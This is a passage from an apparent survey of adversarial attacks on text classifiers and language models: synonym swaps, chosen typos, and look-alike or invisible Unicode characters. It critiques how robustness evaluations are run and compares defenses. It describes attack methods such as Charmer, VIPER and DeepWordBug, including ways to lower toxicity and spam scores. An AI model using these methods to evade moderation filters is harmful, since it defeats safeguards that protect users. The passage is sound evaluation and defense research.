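A label can also stay correct when the meaning changes. Jin and colleagues discuss textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The sentence "a kid with red hat is running" entails that a kid is running, but not that a girl is running. Changing "kid" to "girl" therefore changes the correct answer, although the same swap in a film review would rarely affect whether the review is positive. A test of robustness only needs to preserve the label, which is often a weaker requirement than preserving the meaning.

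A single valid text that fools the model is enough to show that the model is not perfectly robust. But papers usually report a success rate, and counting invalid texts as successes inflates that rate and makes the model look less robust than it is.

### Four constraints and a stricter attack

Morris and colleagues sorted the requirements for adversarial text into four kinds. For each kind, the table shows a change to Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that breaks the requirement.

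| Constraint | Requirement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "summer's" becomes "winter's" |
| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | "compare" becomes "compares" |
| Overlap | Few characters differ | Heavy misspelling of several words |
| Non-suspicion | The text does not look altered | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" |

Which of these requirements matter depends on the attacker, as Gilmer and colleagues had argued for attacks in general. For example, a student trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs the essay to be grammatical.

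Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and an older attack that uses a genetic algorithm. They showed people the original and altered texts and asked them to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the older attack 2.70, both below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4 ("agree"). People also judged which texts in a mixture had been altered by a computer. For TextFooler, they were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

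Jin and colleagues had reported much better results from their own test. Two judges labelled 100 original reviews and their altered versions, and the labels agreed 92% of the time. The judges also rated the similarity of the texts at 0.91 out of 1. Part of the difference in results probably comes from asking judges how similar the texts are. Morris and colleagues point out that people may call two texts similar when they differ by only a few words, even if those words reverse the meaning.

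They then built TFAdjusted, which uses TextFooler's search with stricter filters. They used human ratings to set the minimum word similarity at 0.9 and the minimum sentence similarity at 0.98. They list TextFooler's minimum word similarity as 0.5, although the original paper gives 0.7. They also rejected any swap flagged by LanguageTool, a grammar checker. The table shows the results against BERT. SNLI and MNLI are collections of sentence pairs for textual entailment, and the researchers did not collect ratings for either.

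| Data | TextFooler success (%) | TFAdjusted success (%) | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0 | 13.9 | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2 | 5.3 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 86.6 | 10.6 | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 | – | – |
| MNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 | – | – |

The threshold for word similarity reduced the attack's success rate more than any other constraint. When Morris and colleagues removed only this threshold, the success rate on Rotten Tomatoes rose from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing only the sentence threshold raised it to 28.7%, and removing only the grammar check raised it to 11.6%.

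Loose filters also made TextFooler look like a better search method than it is. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for the genetic attack, but the two attacks used different filters. With the same filters, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often (12.0% against 10.6% with the strict set), though it needed far more queries.

TFAdjusted's reported error rate of 0% understates its grammatical errors, because LanguageTool both filtered the texts and measured the errors. Chiang and Lee tested LanguageTool by putting an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form in correct sentences, and it reported only 0.97 errors per text. They also noticed that many of TFAdjusted's swaps only change the form of a verb, such as its tense. These swaps easily pass the similarity thresholds because different forms of a word have very similar vectors.

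### Ratings of single swaps

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, examined four attacks, including BAE, which also gets its candidates from BERT. For each attack, they showed crowd workers 100 swaps with a few words of context and asked whether each swap preserved the meaning. The second column of the table gives the share of swaps with an average rating above 5 on a seven-point scale, where 5 means "somewhat agree". The other columns give attack success on news articles, first with each attack's own filters and then with a minimum word similarity of 0.5, which TextFooler already requires.

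| Attack | Swaps rated above 5 (%) | Success, own filters (%) | Success, word similarity at least 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| PWWS | 13 | 65.0 | 16.4 |
| BERT-Attack | 7 | 79.4 | 20.7 |
| BAE | 3 | 14.3 | 0.3 |

One fairly lenient filter cut the success rates of PWWS and BERT-Attack by about three quarters. A comparison of the attacks' published success rates would therefore mostly reflect differences in their filters.

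The paper is best known for its estimate that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve the meaning. Nobody rated whole texts to get this figure. Hauser and colleagues called an attack valid only if every swap in it is valid, and calculated

P(valid) = Σ p(i) qⁱ,

where p(i) is the probability that an attack changes i words and q is the share of valid swaps. With q = 0.24, an attack with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, one with two swaps has a 5.8% chance, and one with three has a 1.4% chance.

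The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they are not, but think the assumption makes the estimated share of valid texts too high. They argue, for example, that readers are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes, even if each would be acceptable alone. But dependence could also make the estimate too low. If some texts contain mostly good swaps and others mostly bad ones, more texts will be free of bad swaps than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where the swaps in a text are either all good or all bad, 24% of TextFooler's texts would be valid however many words it changed.

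A larger problem is that the figure measures whether substitutions preserve meaning, not whether they preserve the label. Replacing "romantic ride" with "sappy motorbike" changes the meaning, but the review could still be clearly positive if the rest of it praised the film. We therefore can't use the estimate to determine how often BERT was wrong to change its answer.

### Whether readers give the same label

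In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about texts altered by nine attacks on classifiers of film and business reviews. Participants labelled original and altered texts as positive or negative, and said whether they thought a computer had altered the text. In another part of the survey, they compared altered texts with the originals and rated whether the meaning had been preserved, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).

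| Text | Labelled correctly (%) | Suspected of alteration (%) | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8 | 21.4 | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 65.5 | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 | 63.9 | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9 | 60.3 | 2.11 |

Human accuracy on the BAE texts was close to the 50% expected from guessing, so a classifier that gives the "wrong" answer on them does little worse than a person. For TextFooler, the difference in human accuracy between the altered and original texts was not statistically significant. Most of its altered reviews kept their label, even though their meaning had changed and readers often found them odd.

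Dyrmishi and colleagues write that people would put 28% of altered texts in a different class from the original. But people also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for only about 17 of those 28 percentage points.

TextFooler's success rate depends heavily on the definition used. If 86.6% of attacks on Rotten Tomatoes reviews succeed and 85.9% of the altered texts keep their label, about 74% of attacks produce a valid text that fools the model. This estimate is rough because Dyrmishi and colleagues used a smaller version of BERT and combined three collections of reviews, but it is about seven times the 10.6% that TFAdjusted achieved when attacks also had to preserve meaning and grammar.

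The study by Dyrmishi and colleagues covers only sentiment, where the label is unusually hard to change by accident. In the original test of BERT-Attack, three people labelled 91% of film reviews correctly before the attack and 85% afterwards. For entailment, the figure fell from 90% to 70%. Dyrmishi and colleagues' texts also had at most 50 words, and a bad swap is less likely to change the overall opinion in a longer review.

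Readers in the study were no worse at labelling texts in which the attack had changed more words, but they were more suspicious of them. Limiting the share of words an attack can change may therefore make it harder to notice without making the labels more reliable.

### What AdvGLUE discarded

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used human readers to build AdvGLUE, a benchmark that covers five language tasks and draws on 14 attack methods, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack. They state in the summary that around 90% of the generated examples either changed the meaning or misled human readers. The paper's breakdown does not support this, because automatic filters removed most of the examples before anyone read them.

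For every 100 examples that TextFooler generated from film reviews in one of the five tasks:

- 64 failed to fool all three models that the researchers used to create the benchmark.
- 11 changed more than 15% of the words.
- 11 went to five readers, fewer than four of whom agreed on a label.
- 5 got a clear label from the readers, but not the original one.
- 9 went into the benchmark.

An attack that fools one model and not the others may be valid, so the first group is not evidence about whether attacks preserve meaning. Readers rejected about 16 of the 25 examples they saw, or 63%. That share is high, but the first filter may have raised it. If a swap makes a positive review negative, any good model should change its prediction, so invalid examples are especially likely to fool all three. This could also explain why readers rejected so many of TextFooler's texts here, while most of its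 texts kept their label in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study.

AdvGLUE also provides evidence that models fail on valid text. On the TextFooler examples that passed all the checks, a large version of BERT averaged 42.0% accuracy across the tasks, and DeBERTa, a newer model, averaged 65.1%. The researchers kept only texts that had already fooled three models, so these figures don't estimate how often an attack succeeds. But at least four of five readers had agreed on the correct label of each text.

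### How strict the thresholds should be

The audits do not show that BERT is robust to synonyms, despite the title of Hauser and colleagues' paper. TFAdjusted still succeeded 5% to 15% of the time. In one case, changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" at the start of a review changed BERT's answer from negative to positive, though no reader would take the second version as praise. A stronger search could find more such cases, as the genetic algorithm did.

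Researchers also have to choose the similarity thresholds. Morris and colleagues set them where people agree on average that a swap preserves the meaning. Hauser and colleagues object that this excludes many good swaps with lower similarity. In their ratings, the chance that people accept a swap rises gradually with similarity, so no threshold cleanly separates good swaps from bad ones. A low threshold therefore understates robustness by letting in invalid texts, and a high one overstates it by excluding valid attacks.

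Similarity scores cannot separate substitutions that preserve meaning from those that change it, so any threshold will reject some valid texts, accept some invalid ones, or both. An evaluator can reduce these errors by using a fairly loose filter and then asking people to label a sample of the texts that fool the classifier. Multiplying the attack's success rate by the share of sampled texts that keep their original label gives a corrected estimate. The same people should also label unaltered texts, to measure how often they make mistakes without any attack.

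### Limits on the attacker and the ranking of defenses

The same choices affect comparisons of defenses. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared defended versions of BERT under common limits on attacks. An attack could choose from at most 50 candidates per word and send the model at most 50 queries for each word in the text. It could change up to 30% of the words in a news article (about 13 words on average) and up to 10% in a film review (about 20), and it had to keep sentence similarity above 0.84.

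The researchers chose K and the share of changed words by attacking an undefended BERT. Raising K lowered accuracy under attack, but very little beyond 50, so they stopped there. They therefore set the limit by how much extra candidates helped the attacker, without testing whether those candidates were synonyms. By Chiang and Lee's count, most of the 50 nearest words in an embedding space would not be synonyms.

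Li and colleagues did not vary these two limits for the defended models, so their results do not show whether a smaller K would change the ranking. The ranking changed a lot when they varied other conditions. The table gives accuracy under attack on news articles, in percent. Data augmentation trains the model on attacked texts, and FreeLB++ trains it on altered word vectors. SAFER replaces words at random with synonyms from its own list, and RanMASK hides words at random. Both combine the model's answers to many such versions of a text.

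| Defense | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 27.2 |
| Data augmentation | 38.6 | 42.9 |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5 | 41.8 |
| RanMASK | 37.9 | 49.5 |
| SAFER | 31.8 | 39.3 |
| SAFER, with the attacker's synonym list | 46.6 | – |
| SAFER, with majority voting | 78.6 | – |

FreeLB++, which Li and colleagues developed themselves, is the best defense against TextFooler under the standard conditions, but RanMASK is better against BERT-Attack. SAFER does worse than data augmentation unless the defender knows which synonyms the attacker will use, in which case it does better. Li and colleagues consider this condition unrealistic, because a defender cannot control which words an attacker chooses. Guarantees against word substitution usually depend on the same condition.

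The highest figure in the table, for SAFER with majority voting, is probably misleading. SAFER normally averages the model's scores over the altered versions of a text. With majority voting, it counts only the label predicted for each version, so most small changes to the text leave the output exactly the same. TextFooler uses small changes in the score to guide its search, and without them it stops trying to replace many words. Li and colleagues warn that the improvement may come from hiding these changes from the attack. An attack designed for voting might do much better, as adaptive attacks did against filters for speech.

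The ranking also counts some mistakes as robustness. If an attack changes "riveting" to "baffling" and the defended model still predicts "positive", the prediction counts as robust even though the new word should have changed it. Li and colleagues did not have people check the labels of the altered texts, so nobody knows how much of each defense's score comes from such cases.

### Language models as attackers, judges and targets

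Newer attacks often have a language model rewrite the whole text, which avoids the grammatical errors of word-by-word replacement. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) compares people and language models that paraphrased truthful and deceptive statements to mislead a classifier. A separate group of 349 people read short summaries of the original statements and judged whether the paraphrases followed realistically from those summaries. They rated the language models' paraphrases about as highly as the original statements, but rated the human paraphrases lower. The researchers discarded the 70 lowest-rated of 293 human paraphrases and none of the 278 from language models.

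On this measure, language models preserved the content better than people did. But the readers compared each paraphrase with a three-sentence summary rather than the full statement, so they could have missed changes to details the summary left out.

Researchers also use language models to judge whether rewrites are valid. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), a study of AI-text detectors, tested rewrites made with 36 attack methods. GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, gave the methods average ratings between 4.0 and 4.9 out of 5 for preserving meaning. Three people then checked 300 rewrites and found at least 92% fluent and faithful to the topic. These results are encouraging, but a rewrite can stay on topic and still reverse the original claim, as happens when "baffling" is substituted into a film review.

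In some recent tests the classifier is a language model too. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses language models working together to attack another that classifies texts from written instructions, without training for the task. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) attacks GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and other models released in 2024 and 2025. It again measures whether the meaning survives by the cosine similarity of two text vectors. The vectors come from a different encoder, but Chiang and Lee found several encoders similarly insensitive to bad swaps. Without human labels, a high success rate against these models could have the same flaw as the early results for BERT.

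Some researchers still use the older attacks on language models. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) applies TextFooler and BERT-Attack to scientific papers that language models then review. In a sentence about a model for "implicit relation discovery", TextFooler changed "model" to "paragon", and BERT-Attack changed "implicit" to "explicit". "Paragon" is odd, but readers can easily tell what was meant. Changing "implicit" to "explicit" reverses a technical claim, so a careful human reviewer might also change the paper's score.

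## Typos and misspellings as attacks on text classifiers

Readers notice a typo but usually know which word the writer meant, so the correct label tends to stay the same even though a classifier may no longer recognize the word. A synonym, by contrast, can change the meaning of a sentence without looking wrong.

Researchers mostly study four kinds of edit. An attacker can insert a letter in "computer" ("comnputer"), delete one ("compter"), swap two neighbors ("comptuer") or replace one with a neighboring key ("compuyer"). Researchers usually limit the attack by character-level edit distance. A swap counts as two edits under the standard definition, though some researchers count it as one.

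### What the classifier receives

A classifier first cuts a text into tokens, the units in its vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each. In some models every token is a whole word, and all words outside the vocabulary share one vector for "unknown". *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) points out that seven letters can form about 8 billion strings, while a vocabulary often has no more than 50,000 words. A random misspelling therefore almost always gets the "unknown" vector.

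BERT and most later language models use subword tokenization, which keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into pieces. BERT's tokenizer reads a word from left to right and always takes the longest matching piece in its vocabulary. The table shows the result for an invented vocabulary that contains "beautiful", "be", "ua", "ti" and "ful".

| Input | Whole-word tokens | Subword tokens |
|---|---|---|
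| beautiful | beautiful | beautiful |
| beuatiful | unknown | be + ua + ti + ful |

The model has learned from many reviews that "beautiful" is praise, but its training data rarely contains the four pieces in this order. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives an example in which this swap alone changed a classifier's label for a film review from positive to negative.

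Pruthi and colleagues found subword models more vulnerable to misspellings than whole-word models, even though part of the misspelled word survives. A whole-word model receives the same input for nearly every misspelling of "beautiful", so an attacker can do little more than remove the word. Each misspelling gives a subword model a different sequence, and the attacker can search for the most damaging one.

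Models that read single characters have a similar weakness. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, examined the vectors that such a model computes for misspelled words. The five closest words to "loral", a misspelling of "local", included "moral" and "coral" but not "local".

More recent evidence also points to tokenization. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) reports that, across 16 kinds of character change, models lost a larger share of their correct answers as the number of tokens rose (a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 for three models). Most of these changes used look-alike or invisible characters, so this is only indirect evidence about typos.

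### Random errors and chosen errors

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested translation systems on misspelled text without choosing the errors to fool them. The table gives German-to-English BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. The first two systems read characters and the third reads subwords.

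| System | Clean text | Swapped letters | Neighboring keys | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| char2char | 30.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| Nematus | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 10.7 |

These texts contained far more errors than ordinary writing. In the keyboard test, every word had a typo, and in the swap test, every word of at least four letters did. For the natural errors, Belinkov and Bisk collected mistakes from Wikipedia revisions and language learners, then replaced every word for which they had a recorded error, about 40% of the words in the German test. The natural errors may look less harmful partly because they affected fewer words.

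An attacker who chooses the errors needs fewer of them. HotFlip is a white-box attack that uses the gradient to compare all possible replacements at once. If J is the model's loss, replacing character a with b at position j of word i changes the loss by approximately

∂J/∂x_ij^(b) − ∂J/∂x_ij^(a),

where x_ij^(b) is the input entry that equals 1 when the character is b. The attack then searches for several replacements that work well together.

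Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a character-based classifier of short news articles and succeeded 98.16% of the time. In a test that allowed changes to at most 10% of the characters, the attack changed 4.18% on average, or about ten in a 250-character text. People still understood the articles, and their median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%. When the researchers adapted the attack to replace whole words under strict rules for preserving meaning, it worked on only 41 film reviews, or 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

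DeepWordBug, by Gao and colleagues, is a black-box attack that uses the classifier's scores. One version ranks words much as TextFooler does, but replaces each word with "unknown" instead of deleting it. The attack then makes random misspellings in the most important words.

With up to 30 edits per email, DeepWordBug lowered a spam classifier's accuracy from 96.4% to between 25.8% and 56.3%, depending on how it ranked the words. Misspelling randomly chosen words lowered accuracy to 67.8%. But 70% of the unknown words in this collection were in spam, so misspellings made a message look more like spam. Gao and colleagues note that the attack worked better at getting legitimate mail classified as spam, which doesn't help a spammer. The overall drop in accuracy therefore probably understates the filter's robustness to spammers.

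The same limit is much looser for news articles, which averaged only 41 words. Chosen misspellings lowered accuracy from 90.5% to between 21.3% and 42.5%, but an article with 30 misspelled words is no longer lightly edited. Random misspellings lowered it only to 89.3%. That is hard to explain if almost three quarters of the words had become unknown to the classifier, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of choosing the words.

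### Correcting the spelling first

An automatic spelling corrector can undo many adversarial misspellings. When Gao and colleagues put one in front of a news classifier, accuracy under attack rose from 12.3% to 74.9% for replaced letters and from 14.1% to 62.4% for deleted letters. When the attack deleted two letters from each chosen word, accuracy with the corrector was only 33.7%. They créated the misspellings without the corrector, so these figures may overstate how well it protects against an attacker who knows about it.

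Pruthi and colleagues tested a stronger attacker. It tried each allowed edit until one changed the classifier's prediction. If none did, it kept the edit that lowered the classifier's confidence most and tried adding a second. It could change only the inner letters of words with at least four letters, and it left common function words alone.

The defense is a neural network that predicts each intended word before the text reaches the classifier. It uses the surrounding words, the word's first and last letters, and a count of each letter in between, regardless of order. If it doesn't recognize a word, one version uses a second network trained on more text, and another substitutes the neutral word "a". The table gives percent accuracy on film reviews, where guessing would give about 50%.

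| System | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| BERT with adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Off-the-shelf spelling checker and BERT | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Word recognition with second network | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Word recognition with neutral word | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Swapping a word's inner letters doesn't change the word-recognition network's input. With the neutral-word version, accuracy stayed at 88.3% whether the attacker made no swaps, one or two. Insertions were the most damaging edit.

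The less accurate corrector was more robust. The version with a second network got 6.9% of misspelled words wrong, compared with 10.6% for the neutral-word version, but its mistakes were more varied, which gave the attacker more possible inputs to try on the classifier. Pruthi and colleagues call this property sensitivity and found that it usually affected robustness more than the error rate did.

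They also checked whether the attacked reviews kept their labels. Of 50 reviews that had fooled the classifier, 48 still expressed the original sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews. The sample is small, but the result is much better than synonym attacks usually achieve.

### Robust encodings

A spelling corrector has to pick the right word for each typo. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by giving easily confused words the same code. For example, "aut" could be a typo of "at" or "aunt". If both words have the same code, the classifier receives that code whichever word the writer meant.

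They started with 100,000 common words and linked any two that share a possible typo. Giving every linked group a single code protects best against typos, but it also merges words such as "at" and "about", which share no typo and are linked only through other words. A second method starts with a separate code for each word and merges groups as long as this improves

Φ = γ·Fid + (1 − γ)·Stab.

Each typo gets the code of the most common word it could have come from, and the researchers train BERT on the codes instead of the original words. Stability (Stab) is higher when the typos of common words map to fewer different codes. Fidelity (Fid) falls when common words share a code. The researchers set γ to 0.3.

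This makes an exhaustive test possible. If each word may contain one typo, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions, but most of them have the same codes. For 66% of film reviews, all allowed versions had the same codes. Jones and colleagues could therefore calculate robust accuracy exactly, whereas an ordinary attack gives only an upper bound. The table shows averages over six language tasks, in percent.

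| System | Accuracy on clean text | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | at most 6.6 |
| Word recognition and BERT | 78.2 | at most 35.3 |
| Robust encodings and BERT | 76.1 | 71.3 |

The word-recognition defense did worse here than in its original test, at least partly because the attacker could now put a typo in every word instead of in at most two words. Robust encodings resisted the attacks well but lowered accuracy on clean text by about 10 percentage points, because the classifier can no longer tell some words apart.

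### Charmer and the rules of the test

Both defenses had been tested under rules that forbid changing the first and last letters of each word. The rules came from research on reading, which suggests that people can easily read words whose inner letters are jumbled. But people also mistype first letters, press number keys by mistake and put spaces in the wrong place.

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, tested an attack without these rules. Their black-box attack, Charmer, tries a space at every position to find the 20 where a change hurts the classifier most. It then tries deletions and every available character at those positions, keeps the most damaging edit and repeats. On film reviews it fooled an undefended BERT every time, with an average edit distance of 1.47. TextFooler succeeded 95.16% of the time, with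 an average distance of 17.17.

The next table shows Charmer's success rate on film reviews, in percent, when the researchers dropped one rule and kept the rest.

| Rule dropped | Word recognition | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34 | 0.96 |
| Leave words under four characters alone | 74.61 | 0.96 |
| Edit each word only once | 74.09 | 5.46 |
| Keep the last character | 93.91 | 71.72 |
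| Keep the first character | 98.58 | 88.93 |
| Use only lowercase English letters | 99.22 | 98.09 |
| All | 100 | 100 |

Robust encodings worked as designed, but only against the typos they covered. An evaluator who tested them only under the original rules would greatly overstate their robustness to typos in general.

Dropping the rules can also produce invalid attacks. Deleting the first letter of "never" gives "ever", and changing the last letter of "not" can give "now". Either edit can reverse a sentence's meaning, and Charmer's search does not exclude edits that produce another word. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, whose scores barely change even when a word is replaced with its antonym, so some of Charmer's successes may be invalid.

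### Typos that people make

Typos chosen by an attacker are much rarer than random typos, but they are more likely to cause errors. Suppose a sentence has 300 possible one-letter typos and three of them change the classifier's answer. A random typo then causes an error 1% of the time, but an attacker who can test all 300 always succeeds. The 1% rate is relevant to ordinary users, while the attacker's 100% success rate is the relevant measure of security against a determined attacker.

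Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, inserted misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history into test sentences in six languages. Nine language models, with up to 13 billion parameters, lost between 2.3 and 4.3 percentage points on average across three tasks. The loss was under one point for recognizing what a user wants, such as playing a song. For textual entailment in English, it was between 5 and 11 points, with nearly four misspelled words per sentence pair. On a similar entailment task, the Charmer attack fooled BERT every time with an average edit distance of 1.14.

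Natural-error tests can include invalid examples too. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues treated two words as a typo and its correction if one replaced the other between revisions and they differed by one character. One of their German examples replaces "hören" ("hear") with "hörten" ("heard"), which changes the tense and produces another real word. Such changes in meaning could account for part of the measured loss.

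A spelling checker may miss these errors because it recognizes the word. Belinkov and Bisk ran their natural errors through Google's spelling checker and always accepted its first suggestion. For German, this raised Google Translate's score from 18.6 to 25.0, still far below the 38.7 for clean text. For Czech, which has many possible word endings, the score fell from 12.3 to 11.2.

Artificial typos are only a partial substitute for natural ones. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that training on artificial errors recovered 20% to 50% of the translation quality lost to natural misspellings, but made no significant difference on another collection of noisy text. The usual artificial typos are also based on alphabetic keyboards. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) points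 out that Japanese input software causes different mistakes, such as converting typed text into the wrong characters.

### Current language models

Large language models are robust to random typos in simple classification. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families at typo rates of up to 70%. On entailment, Qwen's results hardly changed at a rate of 10%, and OLMo lost less than 10 percentage points even at 70%. Typos had a larger effect on multi-step arithmetic problems, where Qwen's accuracy fell from about 40% to 27% at the highest rate.

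Chosen typos still work against larger models. On three classification tasks, a faster version of Charmer succeeded 93.5% to 97.1% of the time against Llama 2-Chat, a 2023 language model with 7 billion parameters. The average edit distance was between 1.7 and 2.6. The success rates include any edits that changed the text's correct label.

In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models that choose among options given in an instruction. They used Charmer, DeepWordBug and several attacks that change words or sentences to create altered texts against one model, Jev, and then gave the same texts to five others. To check that each altered text kept its original label, they had two separate language models label it, and an attack passed only if both gave that label. The table shows the percentage of texts for which at least one attack succeeded.

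| Task | Model | Before label check | After label check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Jev | 93.9 | 73.5 |
| Film reviews | Five other models | 64.6–77.6 | 16.7–38.8 |
| Text-message spam | Jev | 81.2 | 64.6 |
| Text-message spam | Five other models | 22.4–56.1 | 10.2–43.9 |

These rates combine all the attacks, so they do not show how much typos contributed. The label check may also discard valid typos that fool one of the checking models but not a human reader, in which case the corrected rate overstates robustness.

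For a smaller benchmark of 141 altered texts, Lan and colleagues had people review every example and allowed spelling errors that readers could easily correct. Even the most resistant of the 30 models they tested misclassified 11.4% of the altered texts whose originals it had classified correctly. The researchers had favored texts that fooled several models, so, as with AdvGLUE, this figure doesn't measure how often new attacks would succeed.

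## Look-alike characters, invisible characters and obfuscation by real users

Unlike a typo, some edits change the classifier's input without changing how the text looks on the screen. Computers store text as code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а", for example, have different code points but usually look the same.

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, sort these edits into four kinds. The table shows how each could disguise the word "spam".

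| Kind of edit | Stored text | A reader sees "spam" if |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letter (homoglyph) | s, p, Cyrillic а, m | the font draws both letters alike |
| Invisible character | s, p, zero-width space, a, m | the font leaves the character blank |
| Reordering | a command to display from right to left, then m, a, p, s | the software follows the command |
| Deletion | s, p, x, backspace, a, m | the software carries out the backspace |

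If a model ignores the command in the third row, it processes the text as "maps". The other edits work like misspellings, because they turn a familiar word into rare pieces or an unknown token.

Deletions are the hardest to use in practice. Most programs don't copy deleted text to the clipboard, so the attacker usually has to send the stored characters directly to the model. If a platform ignores the backspace, readers would see the extra letter, and an evaluation that counts the deletion as invisible would overstate the attack's stealth.

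### VIPER and its readability test

*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) introduced VIPER, which, with probability p, swaps each character for a look-alike. It needs no access to the model. Its easiest setting replaces each letter with one fixed variant that has an accent above or below it. A harder setting chooses among up to 20 characters whose official Unicode names refer to the same letter.

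Eger and colleagues tested whether people can still read the altered text by asking six participants to write down the original sentences. Participants restored 75% of sentences exactly when the replacements were easy, and copied 72.5% of unaltered sentences exactly. Even when VIPER replaced characters with a probability of 80%, participants got at least 93% of characters right on average in every setting. This is much better evidence that the meaning survives than a similarity score from a sentence encoder.

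Software did far worse. At a replacement rate of 40%, three systems that label parts of speech fell below 60% of their normal accuracy. The easy and harder replacements reduced the systems' accuracy by almost the same amount, although people found the harder ones more difficult to read.

A classifier of toxic comments was scored by the area under the ROC curve, on which guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. It seemed to hold up best, losing 30% of its normal score only at a rate of 90%, but a loss of that size takes a classifier at least 60% of the way to guessing.

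At a rate of 10%, VIPER lowered the toxicity scores of 24.1% of toxic comments. Eger and colleagues counted any decrease as a success, even if the comment was still classified as toxic, so fewer comments may have escaped detection. But VIPER chooses characters at random, and an attacker who targeted offensive words would probably do better. Changing an offensive word could lower a comment's total score from 3.29 to 0.11, while changing a word like "he" had little effect.

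### A few invisible edits

Boucher and colleagues searched for where up to five edits would do the most damage. They tested five open-source models and three commercial services: Google Translate, Microsoft's translation service and Google's Perspective, which scores the toxicity of comments.

Look-alikes, reorderings and deletions lowered the performance of IBM's open-source toxicity classifier by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect on it, probably because its tokenizer discards them. On textual entailment, the attack produced a label chosen in advance up to 80.0% of the time when it used the model's scores, and 79.6% when it used only the model's predicted label. A third of the chosen labels were correct, so the expected rate without any edits was about 33%. If every attempt with a correct target label succeeded, about 70% of the attempts with a wrong one did.

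The limit of five edits is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. A single reordering inserts ten characters, and an attacker can add more edits of any kind without changing how the text looks. The tests of commercial services were also small, with 20 sentences for each translation service and 50 for Perspective.

### Cleaning the text, and what it costs

Unicode normalization converts different encodings of the same character to a single form. One version also turns variants such as full-width letters into ordinary ones. It does not change the Cyrillic "а" to the Latin "a", because they are different letters. The Unicode Consortium publishes a table of easily confused characters, called confusables, which software can use to replace look-alikes with a single letter. Software can also delete invisible characters and reorder the stored text to match the order displayed.

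All of these steps can damage legitimate text:

- Replacing look-alikes turns the Russian word "сор" ("litter") into "cop".
- Removing accents turns the German "schön" ("beautiful") into "schon" ("already").
- Persian spelling uses an invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner, to keep neighboring letters apart.
- Text that mixes Arabic or Hebrew with English sometimes needs commands that set the reading direction.

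A more careful rule replaces look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets. This leaves the Russian word unchanged, but it misses an English "cop" written entirely in Cyrillic letters.

Eger and colleagues replaced every character outside the English alphabet and punctuation with the English character that looks most like it. This almost completely undid the easy replacements, with only a small loss on ordinary English text. But the rule would turn a Russian comment into nonsense.

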